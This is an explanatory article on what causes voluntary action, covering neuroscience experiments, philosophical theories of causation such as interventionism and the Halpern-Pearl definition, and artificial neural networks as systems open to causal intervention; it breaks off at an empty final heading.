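# The causal origin of voluntary action, in brains and in artificial agents

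## Voluntary action and the search for its cause

A voluntary action is one that a person or animal controls and could have withheld. Pressing the button for a lift is voluntary, whereas the leg's jerk when a doctor taps the knee is a reflex. Neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers have long studied what causes voluntary actions, and whether any point in the chain of causes counts as the beginning. More recently, some of the same questions have come up about artificial neural networks, programs that learn to choose moves in a game or words in a sentence.

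In a typical experiment, a woman sits at a table with a button under her right index finger. No light or tone signals when to press, and nothing depends on whether she presses now or in ten seconds. After a while she presses. Her finger moved because muscles in her forearm contracted, the muscles contracted because nerve cells in her spinal cord fired, and those fired because cells in her brain did. Something made the brain cells fire too. Did the press begin at some place and moment in her brain, or earlier, when she agreed to the experimenter's instructions?

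These questions matter in court. Criminal responsibility in common-law systems generally requires an intention as well as an act. In England, a killer who lost self-control through fear of serious violence may be guilty of manslaughter instead of murder. *Volition and control in law and in brain science* (Christensen, Rödiger and colleagues, 2024) points out that human behaviour rarely has simple causes, yet a court must still classify a single action as voluntary or not.

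### Voluntary actions, self-initiated actions and intentions

It is hard to test whether a person could have withheld an action, because an observer sees only what the person did. In *The Neurocognitive Bases of Human Volition*, Haggard (2019) therefore describes voluntary action by a cluster of features: it leads to movement, has no external trigger, responds to reasons, aims at a goal, has some spontaneity and involves consciousness. He thinks that no single feature is necessary, though several together may be sufficient. The field still lacks a consensus definition, and Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026) write in *Action fluency and conscious intention* that this has held up progress.

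Haggard suggests that voluntary actions may differ from reflexes in how directly they are caused. A single stimulus produces a reflex at once, while a voluntary action draws together many influences over a long time. Having a cause inside the body is not enough to make an action voluntary. He gives the example of a sudden pain in the abdomen, which makes a person double up and clutch the spot. The trigger is internal, but few would call the movement voluntary. Voting in an election seems highly voluntary, yet it depends on many outside things, even the position of a name on the ballot paper. If he is right, the origin of an action is harder to find the more voluntary the action is, because any one trigger is less likely to stand out.

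A self-initiated action is a voluntary action whose timing is not set by an outside cue. Researchers often use the two terms interchangeably. *Spatial Distance and Temporal Attentional Focus Modulate Voluntary Action Preparation and Awareness*, for example, introduces voluntary actions as self-initiated ones. But an action can be voluntary without being self-initiated. Ody, Kircher and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Effects of Self‐Initiated, Externally Triggered, and Passive Movements on Action‐Outcome Processing*, had people press a button at a moment of their own choosing, press it as fast as possible after a cue, or rest a finger on it while a device moved the finger. The first press is voluntary and self-initiated, the second is voluntary but cued, and the third is hardly an action. Each press made a picture appear. The brain's electrical response to the picture was smaller after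 both kinds of active press than after the passive one, and it did not differ significantly between the two active kinds.

In ordinary usage, an action can be intentional even when an external event triggers it. Mele (2018), in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, describes a driver who presses the gas pedal when the light turns green. Of 202 people surveyed online, about 97% agreed that she pressed it intentionally.

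Intentions can also be proximal or distal. A proximal intention is an intention to act now, such as to answer a knock at the door. A distal intention is a plan to act later. Mele's example is deciding today to write a blurb for a friend's book tomorrow. Neither kind has to come from a decision. When Mele reached his office door one morning, he intended to unlock it and did, but he didn't decide to, because he had never been unsure what to do. *Perception is not all-purpose* sets out the standard philosophical picture, in which distal intentions and information about the surroundings together cause proximal intentions, which then cause the action.

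The woman at the table roughly fits this picture. By agreeing to take part, she formed a distal intention to press the button now and then over the next half hour, and each press then has its own, perhaps faint, proximal intention. Some critics hold that her agreement was the real voluntary action and that the presses merely carry it out. Most experiments still concern the proximal intention, because it occurs close to an event that a machine can time.

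### Why experimenters study finger movements

Psychologists normally control the stimuli a person receives and measure what the person does. This method doesn't work for voluntary action, because a movement produced by the experimenter's stimulus is a response to that stimulus, not a voluntary act. Haggard explains that since the early twentieth century some experimenters have instead told participants to act whenever they feel like it. The experimenter then doesn't know what input produced the movement. Benjamin Libet used such an instruction in his 1983 experiment on the timing of conscious intention.

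Researchers can still measure the output, so it should be simple. A finger press is short, electrodes over the muscle can time its start precisely, and a participant can repeat it many times in a session. Repetition is needed because the slow electrical change on the scalp before a single press is far smaller than the brain's background activity. It shows up only when researchers align the recordings of many presses at the moment of movement and average them.

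Frith and Haggard (2018), in *Volition and the Brain*, note that critics often call the finger movement in these experiments trivial, since people outside the laboratory mostly act to bring something about. The criticism has force because a finding about when someone moves a finger for no reason may not apply to a decision to change jobs.

Recent experiments try to give participants a reason to act. Huang and colleagues gave people 60 seconds to type as many words as they could from a category, such as animals, and interrupted them with a tone at unpredictable moments to ask whether they had been about to type. Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Neural Mechanisms of Self-Generated Action Sequences*, used the Tower of London, a puzzle that takes several planned moves to solve, and compared moves that people worked out themselves with moves that they followed. *Voluntary action as problem-solving*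 used a brain-imaging version of the task with 26 participants. They were slower on the first move than on later ones only when they had to find the solution themselves, which suggests that they were planning. Their self-generated moves came with more activity in frontal and parietal areas that overlap with those found in simpler experiments. This overlap is somewhat reassuring about the finger-press experiments, though the same area could serve different functions in the two tasks.

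### From the muscle back into the brain

One can trace a movement's command back from the muscle to find its source. The last nerve cells before the muscle are the spinal motor neurons, whose fibres run to the muscle and make it contract, in reflexes as well as in voluntary movements.

Many of their commands come from the primary motor cortex, a strip of the brain's outer layer running across the top and side of each hemisphere, with the left strip mainly controlling the right side of the body. This area is a poor candidate for the origin of voluntary action because, as Haggard observes, stimulating it artificially produces movements that feel nothing like voluntary ones, and it also takes part in reflexive and involuntary movements. It does more than relay commands, however. Sadiq and Waugh (2026), in *Spatial and Functional Organization of the Somato-Cognitive Action Network*, found that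 regions between its hand, foot and face areas were 3.4 times as active while people saw a cue for a movement as while they made it.

Two areas in front of the primary motor cortex send signals to it. The premotor cortex, on the outer side of the hemisphere, contributes mostly to movements guided by sights and other stimuli. The supplementary motor area lies mainly on the inner surface, where the two hemispheres face each other, and contributes more to self-initiated movements. The part just in front of it, the pre-supplementary motor area or pre-SMA, was among the areas more active when people solved the Tower of London themselves.

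The basal ganglia are clusters of cells deep in the brain that receive signals from the cortex and send signals back to its frontal areas through the thalamus, a relay station. Because these signals travel in loops, tracing them backwards to find the cause of an action can lead back to the starting point. The parietal cortex, behind the motor areas, receives input mainly from the senses and helps to guide movement. It probably also receives copies of motor commands. Researchers dispute how much it contributes to voluntary action compared with the supplementary motor area and pre-SMA.

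### What the instruments can resolve

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage through electrodes on the scalp. It can time brain activity to less than a thousandth of a second but locates it poorly, because the signal adds up the activity of tens of thousands of neurons and blurs as it passes through the skull. Pigorini, Avanzini and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous invasive and non-invasive recordings in humans*, describe a test of this limitation in epilepsy patients with electrodes both inside and outside the skull. The scalp electrodes detected 90% of the abnormal discharges that covered more than 10 square centimetres of cortex and none that covered less than 6.

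Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) has the opposite strengths. It measures the oxygen level of the blood, which changes when nearby neurons become active. According to Williams and Henson (2018), in *Recent advances in functional neuroimaging analysis for cognitive neuroscience*, it locates activity to within a few millimetres anywhere in the brain but separates events only when they are about a second or more apart. The blood response is also slow, peaking 4 to 5 seconds after the neural activity according to *Social Cognition in Schizophrenia*, a review that covers the method. This limits what fMRI can show about a button press, since much of the dispute concerns the final second before it.

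Fine electrodes inside the brain can record the activity of single neurons to within about a thousandth of a second. In people, this is almost only possible during medical treatment, mostly when doctors implant electrodes for days or weeks to find the source of epileptic seizures. The illness determines where the electrodes go, and they sample only a tiny fraction of the brain. *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* argues that even combining the strengths of all non-invasive methods would not resolve the small groups of cooperating neurons thought to carry information. This is one reason so much of the evidence comes from animals.

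### Preceding, predicting and causing

Better instruments alone would not answer the question, because recording an event before an action does not show what role, if any, the event played in causing it.

Suppose a man makes tea every morning. His bathroom light comes on ten minutes before he switches on the kettle. This morning a van also drove past before he made tea, but it had nothing to do with the tea. A neighbour across the street could use the bathroom light to predict, on most days, that the kettle will soon be on. But the light does not cause the tea, because the man would still make it if someone removed the bulb. The light and the kettle go together because both follow from his getting up. Getting up is a cause of the tea, since he makes none on days when something keeps him in bed.

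Removing the bulb is an intervention, a change to one thing from outside that leaves the rest alone. Watching the window for another thousand mornings would improve the neighbour's predictions, but it would not test for a cause as removing the bulb does.

Brain activity one second before a button press may or may not be a cause of the press. Researchers can now train programs to identify from patterns of brain activity what a person is seeing or about to do, and success at this is easily mistaken for the discovery of a cause. Williams and Henson warn that a program's better-than-chance guesses do not imply that the brain itself uses the information. The order of events can only rule causes out. Libet argued, as Frith and Haggard report, that the felt wish to move came after the brain activity had started and so could not have caused it to start. The earlier activity could have caused the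 movement, but its timing does not show that it did.

The feeling of intention might precede an action without causing it. The psychologist Daniel Wegner held this view, and compared the experience of willing an action to a compass reading, which does not steer the ship. Mele rejects Wegner's conclusion. Both accounts are consistent with people feeling an intention just before they move, so observing that they regularly do cannot show which account is correct.

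Interventions on the human brain are possible but coarse. Nobody can return the woman at the table to exactly the state she was in before she pressed, alter one group of cells, and see whether she still presses.

### Learned artificial agents

With an artificial neural network a researcher can do almost exactly that. Such a network consists of many simple units. Each unit receives numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and applies a fixed function f:

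output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The output then serves as input to further units. Together, the units' outputs make up the network's internal activity, which changes with every new input. During training, an algorithm repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the network's performance. After training, the weights usually stay fixed. Researchers call the network's behaviour learned because no programmer writes the resulting rules.

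In reinforcement learning, the network controls an agent, a program that acts in an environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the current screen of a video game, and produces an action, such as a move to the left. The environment then returns a reward, such as the points scored. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat, in similar situations, the actions that led to more reward.

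A language model is a network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the text so far, the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The program then takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. Developers usually train the model further, often with reinforcement learning, so that it gives useful answers. Choosing one token is the closest a language model comes to a single button press. The comparison is loose because the surrounding program requires a token at every step, so the model does not set the timing as the woman at the table does.

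An artificial network suits causal analysis because a researcher who has its weights can inspect and change every part of it. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies such networks, lists the advantages. Researchers can record every unit's response to millions of inputs without noise, and the units stay the same between studies. They can read every connection and its strength. They can also switch off a unit, force it to a chosen value or rewrite the connections between units, and colleagues elsewhere can repeat the test on an identical copy. Where the program draws at random, researchers can fix the random numbers and rerun it with only one thing changed.

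Access to a neural network's internals doesn't guarantee understanding, though. Amodei recalls that for decades, the conventional wisdom held that neural networks were inscrutable black boxes. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program, which consists of machine instructions without the readable source code. Anyone can read every instruction, but working out what the program does takes reverse engineering.

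## What makes one cause among many the source of an action

Removing the bulb would test whether the bathroom light causes the morning tea. Cutting the power to the whole house would be a bad test because it would also disable the kettle, so the tea would stop even if the light had no effect on it.

The philosopher James Woodward bases his theory of causation, interventionism, on changes like removing the bulb. Roughly, one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. A variable is anything that can take different values, such as whether a light is on or how fast a neuron fires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a "surgical" change, meaning that it can affect the second variable only through the first. Giving patients a drug in a pill may not meet this condition, because taking a pill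 may raise their hopes and so help them recover, even if the drug does nothing. Stimulating the brain with an electrode would raise the same problem if participants pressed a button because they heard the electrode click.

Some earlier philosophers tied causation to human action instead. Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. But barometer readings are correlated with storms because both depend on air pressure, and they will still be correlated if an experimenter freely decides to set the dial by hand and matches it to the pressure. To test whether the readings cause storms, she has to set the dial independently of the pressure, and acting freely does not guarantee that. A definition that relied on free agents would also be of little use for finding the causes of free actions. Interventionists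 hold that any event with the right causal connections can be an intervention, whether or not a person takes part.

Critics object that the interventionist theory of causation is circular, since intervening on something means causing it to change. Interventionists concede that they cannot define causation in non-causal terms. The theory is still useful, because a researcher can know that an electrode drives a group of cells before knowing whether those cells cause a movement.

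### Necessary, sufficient and actual causes

An event can be necessary for an effect, sufficient for it, or both. Oxygen in the blood is necessary for a button press, since without it the woman at the table would be unconscious. It is not sufficient, because she also has oxygen when she doesn't press. Silencing a group of neurons tests whether their activity is necessary for a movement, and stimulating them tests whether it is sufficient, given the state of the rest of the brain.

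Something can be sufficient for an outcome without causing it. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, give the example of a man who takes a contraceptive pill. Taking the pill is sufficient for him not to become pregnant, but he would not have become pregnant without it. A cause also does not have to be necessary. If lightning and an arsonist's match both reached a dry forest, and either alone would have burned it down, the lightning was not necessary for the fire.

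The legal scholar Richard Wright combined the two ideas in a test under which a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were sufficient for the effect. The lightning passes because lightning and dry wood are enough for a fire and dry wood alone is not. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, found that a version of this test agrees, under certain conditions, with a definition he had developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. All of their examples satisfy those conditions.

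Their definition concerns actual causes, the causes of one particular event. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, contrasts these with causes of types of event. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is about a type. The claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused his cancer last year is about an actual cause, and it could be false even though smoking does cause cancer. Similarly, activity in the supplementary motor area might generally cause self-initiated presses without having caused the woman's third press this morning. Averages over many presses are mainly evidence about the type. Holly Andersen (2009), in *The Causal Structure of Conscious Agency*, argues that the two kinds of claim depend on each other, and judging what would have happened in a single case does usually mean relying on what generally happens in similar cases.

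### An action with a backup

The usual legal test for an actual cause is the "but for" test, which says that one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The test fails when there is a backup cause. Suppose that circuit A in a person's brain triggers a button press, and that circuit B would have triggered the same press a moment later if A had not fired. The press would still have happened without A, so by the "but for" test A did not cause it, even though nothing else did.

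The Halpern-Pearl definition begins with a model M, a list of variables with an equation for each that gives its value in terms of the others. Interventions replace equations. Writing A ← 0 means deleting the equation for A and setting A to 0. The context u contains everything that factors outside the model determine. For the two circuits, let A = 1 if circuit A fires, R = 1 if circuit B is ready, B = 1 if circuit B fires, and P = 1 if the person presses. The context sets A and R, and the other equations are:

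B = 1 if R = 1 and A = 0, otherwise B = 0

P = 1 if A = 1 or B = 1, otherwise P = 0

In the 2015 version, X = x (one variable or several, with their values) is an actual cause of an outcome φ in (M, u) if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and φ both actually happened.
- AC2: there is another value x′ for X, and a set of variables W with actual values w, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. In words, if X had been different while the variables in W stayed as they actually were, φ would not have happened.
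- AC3: X contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

If W is empty, AC2 is just the "but for" test. The new element is the permission to hold other variables at their actual values. Since circuit B was in fact silent, one may hold it silent and ask what would have happened without A:

| Situation | A | R | B | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
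| Silence A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Silence A and hold B at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Make B unready | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the third row the person no longer presses, so A's firing was an actual cause. B's readiness was not, because the person presses whenever A fires, whatever value R is set to. AC3 rules out the combined cause "A fired and B was ready", since A's firing is enough on its own.

Earlier versions of the definition also allowed W to take values that it did not actually have, and the first version sometimes gave strange results. If a man loaded a gun that nobody fired, and a prisoner died from someone else's bullet, it counted the loading as a cause of the death. Restricting W to its actual values avoids this, but it changes the result when both circuits fire together and either would have been enough. The two firings together are then the cause, and each is only part of it.

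An experimenter who silences only circuit A will still see the press occur and may wrongly conclude that A had no role in the earlier presses. To detect A's role, she would have to keep B silent as well, which requires knowing that B exists.

The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. A model without separate variables for B's readiness and B's firing could not distinguish the circuit that acted from the one that waited. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to prove any definition of actual causation right, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful. His version also assumes that influence never runs in a loop, although signals between the cortex and the basal ganglia do. A modeller can remove the loop by giving each circuit a separate variable for each moment, so that the cortex at one moment affects the basal ganglia at the next, which affect the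 cortex at the moment after that. The definition gives only a yes or no answer, and *What caused what?* (2017) adds a numerical measure of causal strength.

### If the neurons are enough, what does the intention do?

Circuits and intentions belong to different levels of description. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that if intentions are not identical to brain states, they have no causal role in behaviour, because its physical causes are already sufficient. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls this the leading objection to the view that behaviour has both a sufficient physical cause and a distinct mental one.

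Suppose an intention caused a movement. If every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, some pattern of neural firing was sufficient for the movement. The intention presumably supervenes on that pattern, meaning that it could not have been different without some difference in the brain. Kim adds the exclusion principle that if one property is sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it can also cause that effect. It follows that the intention did not cause the movement.

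Stephen Yablo replies with the example of a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things. It sees a crimson target and pecks. The target's being crimson was sufficient for the peck, so by Kim's principle its being red did not cause the peck. But crimson seems too specific to be the cause, because the pigeon would have pecked at scarlet too. Yablo concludes that a cause should be proportional to its effect, which means it should include all the detail that makes a difference to the effect and no more.

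List and Menzies turn this into a definition. F makes a difference to G if (i) G is present in all relevantly similar situations where F is present, and (ii) G is absent in all relevantly similar situations where F is absent. Suppose a drug cures an illness at any regular dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient who took exactly 150 mg recovers. "A dose above 50 mg" fails condition (i), because 100 mg would not have worked. "Exactly 150 mg" fails condition (ii), because 200 mg would also have worked. The difference-making cause was a dose of at least 150 mg.

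They apply the definition to an experiment that Woodward (2008) introduced to the debate in *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms*. Neuroscientists at Caltech recorded neurons in monkeys' parietal reach region, which encodes plans to reach for particular targets. Their program used average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy compared with 12.5% by chance. Many different spike sequences produce the same average rate, so the same intention can occur with different firing patterns in single neurons.

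Suppose that any of three firing patterns, N₁₁, N₁₂ and N₁₃, can realise a monkey's intention to reach for a piece of fruit (I₁). On one trial N₁₁ occurs and the monkey reaches. In similar situations the monkey reaches when it has I₁ and doesn't when it lacks I₁, so the intention meets both conditions. N₁₁ meets only the first, because if it had not occurred, N₁₂ or N₁₃ probably would have, and the monkey would still have reached. The difference-making cause was therefore the intention rather than the exact firing pattern.

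Sometimes the neural pattern is the cause instead of the intention. If the monkey made some peculiar twist of the wrist only under N₁₁, then N₁₁ would be the cause of the twist and I₁ would not, because I₁ could occur without the twist. Both levels can also be causes at once, when even a slight change in how the brain realised the intention would have prevented the action. List and Menzies conclude that the exclusion principle is true of some systems and false of others, and that one can't work out which by logic alone. An experiment could test this by replacing N₁₁ with N₁₂ while leaving the intention in place. Silencing all the neurons would not separate the two levels, since it would remove the intention along with the pattern.

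The argument assumes that N₁₂ or N₁₃ would have replaced N₁₁. In *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, Jäger raises two objections to List and Menzies' account and develops an alternative from Yablo's work. This casts doubt on their claim that the exclusion principle fails for difference-making causes.

Kim responded that a cause, in his sense, produces its effect and does more than make a difference to it. List and Menzies answer that he never explains what production is, and that if it means being reliably sufficient, then the man's contraceptive pill produces his not being pregnant. This complaint is fair, though someone who finds production intuitive may not mind leaving it undefined. Brain experiments measure what changes when something else changes, so they can test for difference-making much more directly than for production.

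Interventionism faces its own exclusion problem. An intervention on an intention must not affect the action by a separate route, but any change to the intention also changes the neurons that drive the muscles. If the intervention had to leave those neurons unchanged, nobody could intervene on an intention. Woodward's *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022) rejects that requirement and treats changing the intention and changing whatever realises it as parts of the same intervention. This seems right, since testing whether a room's temperature matters does not require heating the room while keeping every molecule at its old speed. Gebharter makes a more technical case that exclusion follows from the theory of causal Bayesian networks, the mathematics of probability and causation on which interventionism relies. *Anti-reductionist Interventionism* (2023) replies to him.

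### How far back the causes go

Even if the woman's intention caused her press, the intention had causes too. She had agreed to the experiment, perhaps because she needed the money, and she could not have agreed if she had never been born. Does each of these count as a cause of the press?

Many philosophers doubt that causation is transitive, meaning that whenever A causes B and B causes C, A causes C. Suppose that pressing either of two buttons, one under each hand, lights a lamp. A woman has decided to press one, and a circuit in her brain selects the left hand. The selection causes a left-hand press, since otherwise she would have used her right. The left-hand press causes the lamp to light, since without a press it would have stayed dark. But the selection did not cause the lamp to light, because a right-hand press would have lit it too. The Halpern-Pearl definition gives the same three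 answers. Researchers who trace an action back step by step can therefore arrive at an event that caused the next event in the chain but not the action.

This doesn't rule out the woman's birth as a cause. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) notes that even philosophers who deny that causation is transitive in general accept it for simple chains in which the last event depends on the first. She couldn't have pressed the button if she hadn't been born, so her birth passes the "but for" test. But it fails List and Menzies's first condition, because in most similar situations in which she was born, she is not pressing a button at this moment.

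The philosopher David Lewis described a chain with the same weakness. He writes a strong letter of recommendation, which gets one candidate a job. A second candidate, who would otherwise have got it, moves to a distant city, marries there and has descendants, one of whom eventually dies. Without the letter, that descendant would never have lived, and so would never have died. Few people would say that the letter caused the death, which Woodward explains by the fact that almost any small change along the way would have broken the connection. By contrast, someone shot at point-blank range would die in nearly any circumstances. *Graded Causation and Defaults* likewise treats causation as a matter of degree, and holds that it can weaken along a chain as the outcome comes to depend on more unusual conditions.

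### The most invariant cause

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias use this difference to say where an action comes from. In their proposal, which Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, set out and criticise, the causal source of an action is the earlier variable with the most invariant relation to it. The relation between X and the action Y is stronger than the relation between W and Y if:

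1. with background conditions fixed, it predicts Y under a wider range of interventions on X than the other does under interventions on W, and
2. it predicts Y across a wider range of changes to the background conditions.

Tierney and Glick name the first property reliability and the second stability.

Deery and Nahmias developed the proposal to deal with a pair of stories by Mele. Danny finds a wallet containing $500, thinks it over and keeps the money. He lives in a deterministic universe, where earlier events and the laws of nature make every later event certain. Manny's life follows the same course, but a goddess named Diana assembled the fertilised egg he grew from so that he would keep the money thirty years later. Many people feel that Manny did not act freely. If Danny's situation is no different in any way that matters, then determinism rules out free will for everyone.

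Deery and Nahmias answer that the two situations differ. Danny's decision is the source of his theft because he would have kept the money whatever the weather or the colour of the wallet. Manny's decision is just as closely tied to his theft, but Diana's decision is tied even more closely to Manny's theft, because she would have planned for a police officer whose presence might have deterred him.

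The proposal gives a sensible result for the woman at the table when the candidates are her agreement and her intention. Her agreement made it likely that she would press at some point, but her intention to press now predicts this press much better. The proposal seems to give the wrong result once the spinal motor neurons are also a candidate. A pinched nerve higher up could stop her intention from moving her finger, but once the motor neurons fire, the finger nearly always moves. Taken literally, the definition then places the source in cells that reflexes also use. Deery and Nahmias mostly compare an agent's decision with things outside the agent, such as Diana or the noise of a lawnmower, where this problem does not arise.

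Tierney and Glick point out that the two conditions can also conflict. A mafia boss hires an assassin, who poisons the victim's dinner on a Thursday. The assassin's decision is the more reliable cause, because the assassin could have chosen many other days or methods, and each choice predicts what happens to the victim. The boss's decision is more stable, because if the assassin had failed, the boss could have hired another. If a source must rank first on both conditions, neither of them is the source of the murder, which is hard to accept. If ranking first or tying for first on one condition is enough, both are sources. But then Manny, who ties with Diana on reliability, is also a source of his theft, and the conditions no longer distinguish him from Danny. Relying on stability alone doesn't work either, because a pothole may be a more stable cause of a crash than the distracted driver who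 hit it, but the driver is still to blame.

A sceptic can reject the whole approach on the grounds that, in a deterministic universe, Danny's theft follows from events before his birth just as Manny's does, and Danny controlled none of those events. Source-incompatibilists, as Buckareff calls them, hold that nobody can be the source of an action if determinism is true, while source-compatibilists hold that a person can, provided the decision comes about in the right way. Deery and Nahmias, who side with the compatibilists, argue that no event before Danny's birth has a strongly invariant relation to his theft, since small changes in circumstances would have sent his life elsewhere. In a later paper, *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, they add that determinism does not make perfect prediction possible in any world with laws like ours. If so, a being with Diana's foresight could not exist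 in such a world, deterministic or not.

Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, denies the sceptic's premise, arguing that modern physics does not support the view that the past fixes people's choices, and that deliberation gives people enough control for their choices not to be mere luck. Even if he is right, everyone's choices still have some causes from before their birth. A sceptic who accepts only a source without such causes will not find one in the woman's brain, however invariant the relation between her brain activity and the press.

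## The argument that an action has no single starting point

Even if we accept that the source of an action can have earlier causes, we may not find such a source. In *Nowhere and Everywhere*, Schurger and Uithol (2015) argue that no single brain event starts a voluntary action. They are arguing against a view of action that many philosophers and neuroscientists hold.

### The received picture

On this view, a person deliberates and then forms an intention that leaves out most of the details. The intention sets off increasingly specific steps, which end in commands to the muscles. Someone who intends to drink from a cup first settles on using the right hand, because the cup is on the right, and motor programs then fix the force and timing of each muscle. One attraction of this hierarchy is that it would make planning manageable for the brain, because a goal such as "I will stand up" is short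 to describe, while the movement itself involves many muscles and joints.

*Why we may not find intentions in the brain* (Uithol, Burnston and Haselager, 2014) compares different philosophers' accounts of intention. Michael Bratman separates future-directed from present-directed intentions, and John Searle separates prior intentions from intentions in action. Elisabeth Pacherie proposes three levels of intention: distal, proximal and motor. She calls fitting an abstract plan to the actual surroundings "situational anchoring".

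According to Uithol and colleagues, intentions in this picture are independent of context, so the intention to eat an apple is the same today as last week, whatever the colour of the apple. They are also discrete, meaning that each has a definite content and its own role in producing the action. Without the intention to grasp the apple, the person would not grasp it, except by accident.

Experimenters who looked for discrete intentions in the brain found them in different places. One group located the intention to move a hand in the pre-SMA, another located the intention to add or subtract further forward in the prefrontal cortex, and a third located the intention to speak in parietal areas and Broca's area, a frontal region involved in speech. Uithol and colleagues take this disagreement to suggest that the experimenters were wrong to assume a discrete state. A defender of that assumption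 could answer that intentions with different contents may well be in different places. But if intentions are as abstract as the standard view holds, it is odd that their location seems to depend on which part of the body will move.

### Playing back a perfect recording

The philosopher Eric Marcus describes a woman in an audience who raises her hand because she intends to ask a question. Anyone who imagines following the physiology of the movement step by step will struggle to find a place for her intention. Schurger and Uithol turn this puzzle into a thought experiment. A researcher has extremely detailed recordings of brain activity from people grasping objects, from deliberation to muscle contraction. She can play them forwards or backwards and zoom in as far as she likes. She is looking for a neural event that meets two requirements:

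1. It causes the action.
2. The very same event is present whenever we attribute the same intention to the person.

Schurger and Uithol want the event that counts as an action's origin to vary reliably with the intention attributed to the person. This rules out the firing of spinal motor neurons, which also happens in reflexes. The event doesn't have to be conscious, but it must recur whenever the person has the same intention. A person might reach for a cup out of thirst one day and to clear the table the next, but the intention to grasp it should be the same. Without this requirement, a researcher tracing the causes backward would have no place to stop.

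Tracing an action back from the muscle leads first to the spinal motor neurons. These receive fibres directly from the primary motor cortex, but also from the premotor cortex, the supplementary motor area and even the primary somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the skin and body. The primary motor cortex in turn receives input from those other three areas, as well as from the parietal cortex, the basal ganglia and the cerebellum. Most of these have many inputs of their own, including from one another. The paths therefore spread out as one traces them back, whereas the conventional view implies that they should meet at the intention.

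This wiring shows which areas could have contributed to a grasp, but not which of them did on a particular trial. The researcher could use her recordings to rule out the fibres that were silent on that trial, although several active paths would probably remain. To establish the first requirement, she would also have to intervene.

Schurger and Uithol add evidence that the neural activity behind a movement varies. While rodents were learning a movement in response to a cue, activity in their motor cortex varied even when the movements were similar, and it became stable only with training. In fruit fly larvae, activating the same neurons twice does not always produce the same behaviour. The neuroscientist Krishna Shenoy and colleagues suggest that the necessary activity can differ every time because the nervous system has to produce the desired movement from whatever state it is in.

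Schurger and Uithol infer that the neural pattern for the intention must vary too, since it is supposed to cause this varying activity. That doesn't follow, because a constant intention could produce different activity depending on the state of the rest of the brain, just as a satnav with a fixed destination gives different directions from different starting points.

### Choosing an action while working out how to do it

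Paul Cisek's affordance competition hypothesis, published in 2007, holds that a person decides what to do and works out how to do it at the same time, whereas the standard view puts the decision first. An affordance is an action that the surroundings make possible, such as grasping a cup within reach. Cisek proposed that the brain's dorsal visual system, which runs from the visual areas towards the parietal cortex, specifies several possible actions in parallel. In his account, frontal and parietal areas and the basal ganglia bias the competition between these actions until one wins and the others are suppressed. Cisek and Pastor-Bernier argue that animals need this arrangement because their options, and the disadvantages of each, change from moment to moment as they move.

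Some of the evidence comes from canonical neurons in monkeys, which respond both when the monkey sees a graspable object and when it grasps one. They respond within about 100 milliseconds of the object's appearance, which Schurger and Uithol consider too fast for a prior intention to drive them. Because each neuron prefers certain objects and grips, its firing can help start and specify a grasp at the same time. In people, Luc Selen and colleagues disturbed participants' arms while they were still making a perceptual decision, and found that the strength of the arm's reflex varied with the evidence accumulated so far. *Illinois Grainger findings challenge traditional neuroscience*, by Bushman (2026), reports that early sensory regions also take part in decisions.

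This is good evidence against a strict sequence of stages, but weaker evidence against a moment of decision, because the competition does end. Schurger and Uithol accept that a commitment to act now can be identified, and place it about 150 milliseconds before the movement, when activity crosses a threshold in their preferred model of self-initiated action. They deny only that an intention has an identifiable beginning before then. A defender of intentions could reply that this commitment is the proximal intention, and that it comes later than people had assumed. *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* (Thura, Cabana and colleagues, 2022) investigates a proposal that deciding on an action and executing it are two modes of a single system, which would blur even the boundary between decision and movement.

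### Feedback from the muscles

The decision may not be confined to the brain. Muscle spindles, the sensors responsible for the knee-jerk reflex, continuously signal how far a muscle is stretched, and their signals can have effects in as little as 12 milliseconds. The brain in turn adjusts the spindles' sensitivity. Schurger and Uithol suggest that signals from the body could therefore help to settle a decision as well as carry it out.

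They call this speculative and allow that the feedback may usually have only a small influence. If so, saying that the brain decides and the muscles obey would be a good approximation, as Newton's physics is for most purposes. *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, a study of actions made through a brain-machine interface, also suggests that intentions do not depend on feedback from an actual movement. On trials without movement, the motor cortex still fired, on average, within about 120 milliseconds of the moment the participant reported intending to act.

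### Intentions as descriptions of behaviour

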